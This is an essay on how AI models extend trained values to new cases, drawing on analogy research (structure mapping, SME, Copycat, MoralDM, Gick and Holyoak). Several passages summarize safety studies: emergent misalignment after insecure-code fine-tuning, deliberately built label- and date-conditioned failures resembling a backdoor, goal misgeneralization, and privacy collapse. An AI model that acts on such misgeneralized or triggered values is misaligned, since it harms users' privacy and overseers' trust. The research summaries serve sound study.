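# Analogical Reasoning and How Learned Values Extend to New Cases

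## What it takes for a trained value to reach a new case

Analogical reasoning means drawing a conclusion about a new case from a familiar one that resembles it. Psychologists study how people do this, lawyers do it when they argue from an earlier decision, and moral philosophers do it when they test a verdict on one situation against verdicts on others. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because they train a model to behave well on a limited set of examples and then release it into situations the examples did not cover. They rely on value generalization, which is how a value the model learned from some cases shows in its behaviour on cases outside the training. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic says it wants them to find the best action even where rules fail to anticipate the situation.

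### How a model acquires values

The models here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Every connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers set these weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes in training, and that the model's behaviour results from a vast number of these adjustments.

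In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and they do most of their deliberate work on its values at this stage. Some fine-tuning is imitation, where the examples contain the responses the developer wants. Some is reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own responses and a score rewards the good ones and penalises the bad.

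How far a model generalizes from an example depends partly on whether the example came from fine-tuning or from the prompt, the text the model receives when someone uses it. In-context learning is when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information through fine-tuning or in the prompt. They found that, overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, though with exceptions.

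A case is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases seen in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes good performance on such cases as a fundamental problem of machine learning, since developers often cannot collect training data that match what the model will meet in deployment. How far a new case lies from the training data depends on which features one compares. A forum essay, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, gives the example of an image classifier trained on forks with three to five tines and then shown a fork with six. The new fork falls within the range of the training examples in material, overall shape, lighting and angle, but not in number of tines, and the classifier may well get it wrong. With values, it is much harder to identify which features matter.

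### One set of examples, three values

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several thousand conversations in which a patient has confided something, such as a pregnancy, a diagnosis or treatment for drinking. The patient's employer asks the model for this information, and the model always declines. The patient has not agreed to let the employer know in any of these conversations. When the developer tests the model on new conversations of the same kind, it declines again.

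The model then manages a household's messages. The nineteen-year-old daughter, whose father pays her university fees, has written to her aunt that she wants to give up her course. Her father has his own AI agent, a model that carries out tasks for him with little supervision. While drawing up the family's budget for next year, the agent requests the daughter's message from the household model.

Lawyers and designers already worry about requests like this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents may carry information between contexts that people keep apart. For example, an agent booking a medical appointment may need to share the patient's medical history, but it should not share their finances. Privacy protections designed for one person and one agent may not be enough when agents deal with each other. The families in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*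 (2025) wanted clear boundaries between the agents in a home, and the study proposes separate memories for each agent and a conversation to get consent before one agent shares information with another.

What the household model does will depend on what it learned from the patients. At least three values fit every conversation in its training:

- Medical information does not go to employers. A model with this value sends the message, because a university course is not a medical matter and a father is not an employer.
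- What someone tells in confidence goes further only with that person's permission. A model with this value asks the daughter and does as she says.
- Private information about a person stays away from anyone who has power over that person and could use it against them. A model with this value withholds the message. Even the daughter's permission might not change that, since she depends on her father's money and may not feel free to refuse.

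These three rules (the medical rule, the consent rule and the power rule) all earn a perfect score in training. The consent and power rules both looked protective when the father was asking, but they give different answers if the daughter's agent asks for one of her father's messages. The consent rule still requires asking the person who wrote it, while the power rule allows the message to be shared because the daughter has no power over her father.

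More training examples would rule out some of the candidate rules, and developers should add them. A conversation in which the patient consents and the model passes the diagnosis on would fit the consent rule but not the other two. One in which a nosy neighbour asks for the diagnosis and the model refuses would count against both the medical rule and the power rule. But an old philosophical argument holds that adding examples never leaves only one candidate. Nelson Goodman made it in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) applies Goodman's point to machine learning: no dataset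 covers every possible example, and the data underspecify the generalizations that produced them. Saul Kripke drew a related conclusion from Wittgenstein, which *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarizes as the claim that no finite record of how a person has applied a rule determines a unique next application.

A language model can be deliberately trained to follow a rule with a date in it, though nobody expects one to learn such a rule by accident. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B; "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on A-labelled questions only. Accuracy on those questions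 rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. In a further version, which closely resembles grue, the labels were years, and training on tasks from 2025 left the model performing poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027.

These failures are there by design, and natural ones may look quite different. The mathematics behind them is of wider interest. Barzdukas and colleagues treat a model's behaviour as a mixture,

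π = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + … + wₙπₙ,

where each πᵢ is a fixed policy, or way of behaving, and each wᵢ is its share. Under reinforcement learning, the share of every policy that scores below the best shrinks towards zero. Among policies that tie for best, one that began with a larger share keeps gaining on one that began with a smaller share. The medical, consent and power rules tie in just this way on the patient conversations. If the picture carries over, training would weed out the habit of blurting things to employers and then favour whichever of the three rules the model already leaned towards. That is a loose inference, because a real network does not consist of fixed policies with adjustable shares. But it does suggest where to look: at what the model brought to the training, as well as at the examples.

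It also helps to separate a wrong value from a lack of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour in some setting if the behaviour can be seen as pursuing that goal, and it notes that several goals may be consistent at once. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is able to pursue the intended goal in a new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. A household model has misgeneralized if it understands the message and sends it because no employer is involved, whereas a model that sends it because it cannot tell what the message is about lacks the ability.

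Giving reasons may settle what examples cannot. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) makes a similar argument about how an AI system could work out what a person values. This is hard partly because choices are ambiguous. A shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. It is also hard because people never get to show an attitude towards most of the things they care about. Yet anyone can guess that a stranger would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because that wish follows from others, such as the wish to stay healthy. An observer who knows what a value is for can work out other values from it. By the same logic, patient conversations that included a reason ("she could lose her job over this") would be consistent with fewer candidate values. De Font-Reaulx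 does not test his argument experimentally, and a reason can itself be extended in more than one way. For example, the daughter could lose her fees, which is a bit like losing a job. Researchers can test whether stated reasons steer a trained model, and one group has done so with preferences about cheese.

There may also be no right answer for the model to find. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith compares our judgments about familiar cases to training data and unfamiliar cases to out-of-distribution inputs, and he doubts that every moral concept has a single correct extension. People may still care a lot about which extension an AI system adopts. Carlsmith adds that many of these puzzles have modest stakes and that a well-behaved system could often just ask. In the household example, asking is not entirely neutral, because asking the daughter already follows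 the consent rule and asking the father reveals that there is a message.

### Spread during training and comparison in use

Similarity between cases can matter both during and after training. During training, each update changes weights that the model also uses for other things, so training on one kind of case changes behaviour on others. After training, the model can compare a new case with cases it knows from the prompt, a written policy or memory, and reason about whether a father who asks for this message is like an employer who asks for a diagnosis.

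*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest real experiment to the spread described in the household story. The researchers wrote 3,000 exchanges with an office assistant, each with two equally useful responses. In one, the assistant looked through whatever emails and files it thought relevant. In the other, it asked the user before drawing on them. Nothing in either set violated anyone's privacy. The researchers fine-tuned six models, all now old, and tested them on 493 scenarios from other settings in which a model has to judge whether to share something. Models trained to use information without asking lost 70.2% of their original accuracy on average, while those trained to ask lost less than 1.5%. The first group had extended a permission that was proper for one role to others. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the drop, because when the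 same team fine-tuned models on real conversations full of sympathy or customer service, performance on privacy fell by about a fifth, while scores for common sense and for safety against malicious requests barely changed.

How far a lesson spreads depends on more than the wording of its examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes. The models began to behave badly in matters unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. Most of the effect vanished when the same code was presented as material for a security course, which changed the implied intention but left the text nearly identical. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reason such narrow training has such broad effects is still contested.

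Most people think of analogy as comparison in use, in which someone compares a familiar case (the source) with a new one (the target). Training can extend a model's habit from offices to hospitals without any such comparison, by adjusting the model's weights. The two processes can be hard to tell apart from outside. If the household model sends the daughter's message, its training may never have covered requests within a family, or it may have compared the father with the employer and found them unlike. The first problem calls for different training, while a better instruction might fix the second. Engineers who work on privacy already choose between these approaches. *PrivAct* (2026) contrasts methods that enforce privacy at the time of use, through prompts or a supervising agent, with its own method, which trains the preference into the model.

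### Which likeness counts

Students of analogy distinguish surface similarity from relational structure. Surface similarity is likeness in topic, wording, objects or setting. Relational structure is how the parts of a case bear on one another, for example who owes what to whom and why. In the household case, the father's request has little surface similarity to the employer's, since it involves no clinic, illness or workplace. But the relations match rather well, because in both cases someone with power over another person wants to know what that person told somebody else. Two requests can also be similar on the surface but differ in their relations. A specialist who is treating the patient might ask for the same diagnosis in nearly the same words as the employer, but ought to get a different answer.

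According to structure mapping, a leading theory of analogy, people match two cases by their relations and carry conclusions from one to the other. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), said that people handle new situations by analogy to earlier experience, and that AI systems will need to do the same. If trained values spread to cases with similar relations, the patient conversations should help the daughter, but if they spread to cases with similar surface features, her father gets the message. The question is whether we can learn from research on analogy which kind of similarity will matter, both when a lesson spreads in training and when a model compares cases in use.

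Few people have directly asked what it takes for a trained value to reach a new case, and the link between legal reasoning and AI alignment is recent and partly conjectural. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) likens a model that extends its training data to a judge who extends precedents, the earlier decisions that guide later ones. He points out that precedents may support several extensions equally well. Alignment researchers, who try to get models to act on human values, had already begun to borrow from legal theory, though Caputo wrote in 2024 that lawyers mostly had not noticed. Caputo's comparison is based on shared structure and leaves open whether a network generalizes as a judge does.

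Direct measurements are scarcer. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked people how similar various actions were and how they rated them on ten aspects of value, such as honesty and fairness. Artificial agents then learned those ratings by trial and error. Agents whose similarity judgments matched people's learned more safely and generalized better, so similarity matters for learning values, at least in a small, simple setting. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, found that in language models, similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicts whether training on one shifts the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applies the two values is a better predictor (0.45). It is an open question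 whether that internal similarity has much to do with the relations that psychologists write about.

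## How an analogy carries a conclusion from one case to another

In 2013 the United States Supreme Court struck down parts of the Voting Rights Act, which protects voters from discrimination. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that this was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". In both cases something keeps a harm away, and somebody treats the absence of the harm as a reason to get rid of the protection, even though an umbrella looks nothing like a statute. Throwing away the umbrella would be a mistake, so Ginsburg concluded that striking down those parts of the law was a mistake too.

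Gentner and Forbus (2025) use this remark to introduce the task of a theory of analogy, which is to explain how people match two such different situations and draw a conclusion from the match. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a likeness in relations, meaning that the parts of one case are connected in the same way as the parts of the other, whether or not the parts themselves are alike.

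### Analogy, likeness and rules

The definition rests on Gentner's (1983) distinction, in *Structure-Mapping*, between attributes and relations. An attribute describes one thing, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation connects two or more things, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". The kind of comparison depends on whether two cases share attributes, relations, or both. Another star system is literally similar to ours because it has both a yellow sun and planets that revolve around it. An atom is analogous to the solar system because the electron revolves around the nucleus, even though the nucleus is not yellow. A sunflower merely looks like the sun, because they share only attributes such as color. These distinctions are matters of degree, and an analogy becomes closer to a literal similarity as the objects share more attributes.

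Applying a rule differs from drawing an analogy. "The hydrogen atom is a central force system" also gives the atom a structure of relations, but a central force system consists of placeholders, with no colour or temperature to leave out, so everything in it applies to the atom. If the rule is that nobody may pass on a confidence without permission, and this message is a confidence, then nobody may pass it on without permission. The conclusion must be true if the premises are. Reasoning from one case to another gives no such guarantee. Some of what is true of the source case will be false of the target case, so the conclusion is a guess that still needs checking.

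### Gentner's theory

An older approach measured similarity by counting the features that two things share and subtracting those they don't. Gentner argued that this fails for analogies. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, and whether both are cylindrical makes no difference. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

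In structure mapping, people instead line up the relations and let the objects follow. Gentner and Forbus give a tiny example: Fido chased Fluffy, and likewise Fluffy chased Squeaky. The two chases match, so the chasers correspond (Fido and Fluffy) and so do the chased (Fluffy and Squeaky). This requirement, that matching relations bring their parts along in the same roles, is called parallel connectivity. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write it as

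Map(R(x₁, x₂)) = R′(y₁, y₂) ⇒ Map(x₁) = y₁ and Map(x₂) = y₂.

Each thing may also have only one partner. Fluffy appears in both chases and matches herself perfectly, but she can't be her own partner because she is already paired with Squeaky.

These constraints still leave too many relations to choose from. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, yet people who compare the atom to the solar system carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over relations that stand alone. Mass is connected to attraction, distance and motion, while temperature is not. If the planet were more massive than the sun, for example, the sun would revolve around it.

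The connections are themselves relations, but they hold between statements rather than objects. Gentner calls such relations higher-order. An example is "the attraction causes the planet to revolve." These relations also supply the analogy's conclusions. If Fido chased Fluffy and so Fluffy hid, we may infer that Squeaky hid too. Gentner calls this a candidate inference because it might be false.

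There is decent evidence that people focus on relations when they interpret comparisons. In one set of studies that Gentner describes, people wrote down what they thought comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant, and judges who did not know the theory classified each statement as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same people's descriptions of the individual objects did not. People also gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons they had interpreted with the most relational statements.

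### The Structure-Mapping Engine

The theory is precise enough to run as a program. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, illustrate their program, SME, by comparing water flow with heat flow. In the source case, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial. In the program's description of this case, the beaker has greater pressure and is wider than the vial, water is a liquid with a flat top, and the pressure difference causes the flow. In the target case, heat flows along a bar from warm coffee to an ice cube. The coffee is hotter than the ice cube and is also a liquid with a flat top, but the description does not include a cause for the heat flow.

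SME starts by finding local matches. It pairs every statement in one description with every statement in the other that uses the same relation or attribute, and then pairs the things that fill the same roles in those statements. It does not yet check whether the pairs are compatible. "Hotter than" in the heat case matches both "higher pressure than" and "wider than" in the water case, since all three are comparisons of size. Water pairs with heat, because both flow, and also with coffee, because both are liquids. This example has 14 local matches.

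**Consistent clusters.** It then finds which matches can't go together because they give something two partners or match a relation without matching its parts. The compatible matches form connected clusters.

SME merges the clusters into global mappings, the largest consistent combinations it can make. Here it makes three. One pairs pressure with temperature and water with heat, another pairs width with temperature, and the last pairs water with coffee. SME then looks for statements in the source that connect to the matched structure but have no counterpart in the target. The pressure mapping has one, the statement that the difference in pressure causes the water to flow. SME copies it to the target, replacing each source item with its match, and infers that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

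SME scores each match by how well it fits and passes 80% of that score down to the matches between its parts. Matches under a lot of shared structure therefore score highly, which is how SME implements systematicity. The pressure mapping totals 5.99, the width mapping 3.94 and the mapping of water to coffee 2.44.

The pressure mapping also has the most matches, so this example doesn't show how much a causal relation matters, but a smaller one does. Suppose that in one description Fido chased Fluffy, so Fluffy hid from Fido, and in another Fluffy chased Squeaky, so Squeaky hid from Fluffy. In both, Fluffy is also described as small, black, furry, green-eyed and bad-tempered. One mapping pairs Fluffy with herself and has six matches: the five attributes and Fluffy. The relational mapping pairs Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky, and has only five: those two pairs, "chased", "hid from"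 and "so".

We can score them using just two of SME's rules, the 80% rule and a rule that gives 0.5 to any two statements with the same relation or attribute. A match with two sources of support, *a* and *b*, scores *a* + *b* − *ab*, which never exceeds 1.

| Mapping | Statements | Animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational, 5 matches | "so" 0.5; "chased" and "hid from" 0.7 each | two pairs, 0.806 each | 3.51 |
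| Fluffy with herself, 6 matches | five attributes, 0.5 each | one pair, 0.922 | 3.42 |

The relational mapping wins narrowly because of the word "so". Without "so", "chased" and "hid from" get only 0.5 each, the relational mapping's total drops to 2.28, and Fluffy pairs with herself. A sixth shared attribute would also reverse the result by raising the other mapping's total to 3.95. The full program has more rules, so the exact numbers matter little, but the example shows that enough surface similarity can outweigh the preference for systematicity.

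The designer chooses how strong the preference is. In Gentner and Forbus's 2025 version of the water example, the pressure mapping scores 0.98 and neither rival scores above 0.02. The 1989 program also had a separate set of rules for analogies, which ignored loose attributes. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues explain in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (2017) that the program's designers later dropped these rules because using them would require people to know in advance what kind of match they would find.

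### The confidentiality example, relation by relation

The same procedure applies to the household model from the previous section, which learned from conversations about patients and was then asked for the daughter's message. What follows applies Gentner's theory by hand, and nobody has shown that a neural network stores cases in this form.

| Source: the patient conversations | Target: the household |
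|---|---|
| The patient told the clinic about a diagnosis | The daughter told her aunt about leaving her course |
| The patient has not agreed to let the employer know | The daughter has not agreed to let her father know |
| The employer pays the patient's wages | The father pays the daughter's fees |
| The employer asks the model for the diagnosis | The father's agent asks the model for the message |
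| The model declines | ? |

The analogy matches elements that play the same role, so the patient corresponds to the daughter, the clinic to the aunt, the employer to the father, and the diagnosis to the plan to leave. It leaves out everything that makes the source case medical, including the fact that the clinic is a clinic.

Two of the rows need adjusting before they match. The employer asks in person but the father has an agent, so two people in the target case could fill the role of asker. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, describe a standard remedy, which is to group things that play equivalent roles. Father and agent then count as a single asker. Paying wages and paying fees are also different relations. In Gentner and Forbus's account, people can replace two such relations with a slightly more abstract one that covers both,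 as when "raced around after" and "repeatedly texted" both become "pursued". Here both kinds of payment could become "supports financially".

It looks obvious that the question mark should become "the model declines". But SME would not carry that over from the table as it stands. It copies a statement only if the statement is part of a structure that already matches, and "the model declines" is just one more fact on the list. For the same reason, SME never infers that the coffee is wider than the ice cube. It needs a higher-order relation, a "because", that ties the refusal to some of the other rows. The consent, power and medical rules each supply a different one:

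- If the model declined because the patient had spoken in confidence and had not agreed, the inference is that it should decline now because the daughter has not agreed.
- If it declined because the employer had power over the patient and could use the diagnosis against them, it should decline now because the father has power over his daughter.
- If it declined because the information was medical and the asker was an employer, then the refusal carries over only if leaving a course is a medical matter, which it isn't.

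Once there is a reason for a conclusion, structure mapping explains well how both carry over to a new case. It doesn't explain where the reason comes from. The training conversations contained many refusals but no reasons, so the reason has to come from something else, such as what the model already knew about why people keep secrets.

Even with a reason, the inference needs checking. According to Gentner's encyclopedia entry, the mapping must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what one already knows about the target and, if the reasoner has a goal, the inference should bear on it. Lining up two cases also highlights differences between things in the same role. An employer and a father both control the money, but the father presumably cares about his daughter, and he does need to know what next year will cost. The reasoner still has to decide whether this difference is a good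 enough reason to send the message.

### Does purpose guide the match?

In Gentner's theory, the reasoner's goals help decide what to compare and what to do with the result, but they don't affect the matching itself. In a rival account that the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed in 1989, usually called the multiconstraint theory, goals affect the matching directly. Petersen and colleagues summarize its three constraints. Isomorphism favours one-to-one, complete matches. Semantic similarity favours pairing things with similar meanings. Pragmatic centrality favours whatever matters for the purpose at hand. A mapping doesn't have to satisfy any of these fully, and the best mapping is the one that satisfies them best overall. One thing can even match two others if the other constraints favour it strongly enough, so the father and his agent could both correspond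 to the employer without any regrouping.

Gentner objected to building purpose into the matching because people can learn something from an analogy that they weren't looking for. SME doesn't need to be given the point of a comparison in advance, so it can find one that nobody specified. The two positions have since moved closer. SME now accepts filters that let a larger task restrict the matching, though it runs without them by default.

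The difference still matters when a model is working on a task. Suppose the household model is helping with the budget. If its purpose comes in only after the matching is done, it will detect that the father resembles the employer and then have to decide whether the budget is more important. If its purpose shapes the matching, it may match the relations about money instead of the ones about confidence, and never detect the resemblance. An overseer would be able to find some trace in the model's reasoning if it wrongly put the budget first, but there might be no trace if it missed the resemblance.

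### Copycat

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell disagreed with Gentner on a more basic point. In the late 1980s they developed Copycat, a program to solve letter-string puzzles. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does lmn change to? The usual answer is lmo, on the rule that the last letter moves one step up the alphabet. But lmd is also valid, as Petersen and colleagues point out, on the rule that the last letter becomes a d. This is a simpler version of the problem in the patient conversations, because more than one rule fits the single example.

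Other strings don't fit the rule as stated. With xyz, for example, there is no letter after z. Someone might give up and answer xyd, but wyz is a neater solution. The string abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz stops at the end, so one can read xyz backwards and swap "last" for "first" and "next" for "previous", which changes x to w. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this kind of swap a conceptual slippage.

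Copycat builds its description of a string while comparing that string with others, so it may describe abc differently depending on what abc is compared with. It does this with many small procedures, called codelets, which detect that one letter follows another, group letters together, or break up a group that isn't helping. Which codelet runs next depends partly on chance and partly on a network of concepts, such as "successor" and "opposite", which become more active as they prove useful.

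### Who writes the description?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, turned this difference into a general objection. They argued that programs like SME skip the hard part because they start from descriptions that a person has already written. In their view, making sense of a situation and finding an analogy for it are parts of one process, which they called high-level perception, and can't be separated even in principle. They therefore rejected the defence that some other module will one day supply the descriptions.

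The water and heat example is open to this complaint. The program's input described heat as something that flows from one place to another along a bar, using the same four-part relation as for water. Seeing heat as a thing that flows is most of the insight, so this description left little for the program to discover.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues gave several answers in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). The descriptions they give SME usually include irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so SME has to find the right mapping among competing ones. Some descriptions are very large, at least compared with Copycat's, and many were generated by other programs built for other purposes. They agreed that people alternate between building descriptions and comparing them, but thought researchers could still study the two separately.

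Their best example is PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses SME as a component. PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when someone drops a hot brick into cold water. It had no concept of heat flow and could not explain the changes, so it searched its memory for something that behaved similarly. It found a case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and used SME to match the two cases. From this match it built a new process for temperature, which it then had to work out in more detail because it wasn't clear what corresponded to the liquid. The analogy changed the program's description of the target case, and matching was still a separate part of the system.

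PHINEAS is a good answer to the claim that the two can't be separated, but a weaker one to the worry about hand-made descriptions, since people still chose the vocabulary in which it described liquids and bricks. Copycat has the same problem at a lower level. Burns (1995), reviewing *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Hofstadter's book on such programs, noted as a potential criticism that the designer writes the codelets in advance. By 2017, Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues were using the word "tailorability" for the danger that a modeller will choose, often without realizing it, a description that makes the program produce the right result. They recommended using descriptions from independent sources wherever possible, and conceded that it is still an open question which relations people use to represent a given situation.

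MoralDM, a program by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, applies these ideas to moral choices. It reads short dilemmas and chooses what to do, partly by using SME to compare them with cases it has stored. In one dilemma, a dam will make 20 species of fish extinct. Opening it would save them but cause two other species to die out. MoralDM treats directly causing an extinction as a violation of a protected value, one that ordinary gains can't outweigh, so it leaves the dam shut, as most people in the original experiments did. Its choices matched the majority's across several experiments, and it improved as it stored more cases.

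A language system turned these dilemmas into relations automatically, with about 31 relations per case on average. But people first had to rewrite the dilemmas in simplified English, and their wording can change the result. In the text, opening the dam "would cause" extinctions, while the 20 species die "because of a dam". If the text had said that the operator would cause 20 extinctions by keeping the dam shut, both options would presumably have violated the protected value, leaving MoralDM no basis for preferring inaction. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether letting something happen counts as causing it, but here the wording settled that question before any comparison began.

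The household request can also be described in more than one way. In the table above, the daughter "told her aunt" something and her father "asks for the message", which makes the employer a natural match. Someone else might write that a student is about to leave a course and that the sponsor paying for it is asking what next year will cost. The obvious source case is then a scholarship fund that asks a college whether a student is still enrolled. Colleges routinely answer that question, so the inference is that the model should tell the father. Both descriptions are accurate, and both mappings are consistent and held together by reasons, so systematicity gives no strong grounds for choosing between them.

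Forbus and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the results of a comparison depend crucially on the descriptions that go into it, which can vary between people and contexts. They agreed with Chalmers and colleagues that how these descriptions are made matters, but disagreed about how to study it. For a model that has to extend a value to a new case, describing the case may matter more than matching it to another. A developer who gives the model two neatly written cases and asks whether they are alike has already described them for it. In the household example, the model has only a folder of messages and a question about the budget, and it has to notice for itself that one of the messages was shared in confidence.

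## Why people miss the right comparison and what helps them find it

People can miss a useful comparison even when they know a case that would help. Psychologists divide analogical reasoning into stages to find out where the failure occurs. In retrieval, a person recalls a relevant earlier case without being told which one it is. In mapping, they carry a conclusion from that case over to the new one. Some people go on to schema abstraction, in which they store the pattern the cases share, called a schema, apart from the details. Someone can be good at one stage and bad at another, so a person who maps well may still miss a comparison because the right case never comes to mind.

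### The radiation problem

The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy it, but they would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in. Weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue? One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, where their effects add up. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of this, and both needed prompting.

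Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had students read a story with a similar structure before trying the problem. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. The general divides the army, sends each group down a different road, and has them all reach the fortress at once. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays, so the story suggests dividing the rays.

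Most students could use the story when the researchers told them to try. In one experiment, 76% of them found the solution in full or in part, compared with 8% of students who read no story. When the story had the general use the same tactic for a parade instead of an attack, 49% found it. The general's problem in that version was less like the doctor's, so the students must have been using more of the story than the general's solution.

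The researchers then tested whether students would retrieve the relevant story on their own. Students memorized three stories, including the general's, for what looked like a memory experiment, and after a short break they tried the radiation problem. Some were told that one of the stories might help, but not which one or how. Of the 12 students who got this hint, 11 found the solution, compared with 3 of the 15 who didn't get it. Two of those three gave only partial answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so the students without a hint had what they needed in memory.

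| What the students had | Found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| Three memorized stories, no hint | 20% |
| Only the general's story, memorized, no hint | 41% |
| The same students, after a hint | 76% |
| The general's story to reread, and advice to use it | 76% |
| Three memorized stories and a hint | 92% |

These groups had between 12 and 50 students each, and the difference between memorizing three stories and memorizing one could be chance. The effect of the hint is much too large to be chance, and Bauernschmidt later replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Working on the problem before reading the story didn't help much either. Another 20 students spent ten minutes on the problem, read and recalled the general's story, then returned to the problem. Only 35% solved it then, and another 30% solved it after a hint.

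Retrieving a case isn't always an advantage. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Of the students who read this version, 80% suggested operating to clear a path for the rays or pushing a tube through to the tumour, although the problem rules out an operation. Only 43% of the other students did. Students who read a helpful story also came up with fewer alternatives to its solution, and may have stopped looking once they had found one answer.

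### What brings a case to mind

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) tested which kind of similarity triggers retrieval. In their second experiment, students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses. She offers him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A week later the students read 20 new stories, each related to one of the old ones, and wrote down any old story that came to mind.

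There were four versions of each new story. For Karla's story, they were:

- An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who has shot at her and missed, and he promises to leave eagles alone. This has similar characters and the same plot.
- An eagle has already given feathers to a sportsman in return for such a promise, but he kills her with a bolt that carries them. The characters are similar but the plot is different.
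- A country called Zerdia survives a neighbour's badly aimed missiles, offers to sell the neighbour its computers, and gets a promise of peace. The plot is the same but the characters are different.
- Zerdia has already sold computers to its neighbour, which uses them to guide the missiles that defeat it. Neither the characters nor the plot match.

Other people rated either how sound each match was, meaning how well someone could predict one story from the other, or how similar the two stories were.

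| Shared with the old story | Old story came to mind | Soundness (1 to 5) | Similarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Plot only | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Shared characters had a very large effect on which stories people remembered and almost none on which they judged to be sound matches. The pattern was reversed for shared plots. General similarity can't explain which stories people remembered, because they rated stories that shared only a plot as more similar than stories that shared only characters.

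The students still had the plots in memory but needed similar characters to recall them. To check whether students had forgotten the plots, the researchers had a new group read the old stories and, a week later, choose which of two new ones matched better. When both new stories had characters similar to the old ones, students picked the one with the matching plot 82% of the time. When neither did, they picked it 55% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

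Surface similarity dominates retrieval more in some studies than in others. In Gentner and colleagues' first experiment, people recalled the old story 44% of the time when the new one shared only its plot, and 78% of the time when it shared characters. They also describe work by Holyoak and Koh in which surface and structural similarity had about equal influence on whether people spontaneously used an earlier problem. So relational structure helps retrieval, but less reliably than surface similarity.

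A program called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen", offers an explanation. It searches memory in two steps, and the first is quick and crude. The program reduces every case to a list of how many times each relation or attribute occurs in it. It then scores each stored case against the new one:

score = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ,

where aᵢ is how often item i occurs in the new case and bᵢ is how often it occurs in the stored case. Only the best-scoring case and any within 10% of it go on to the second step, where the Structure-Mapping Engine compares them with the new case in full.

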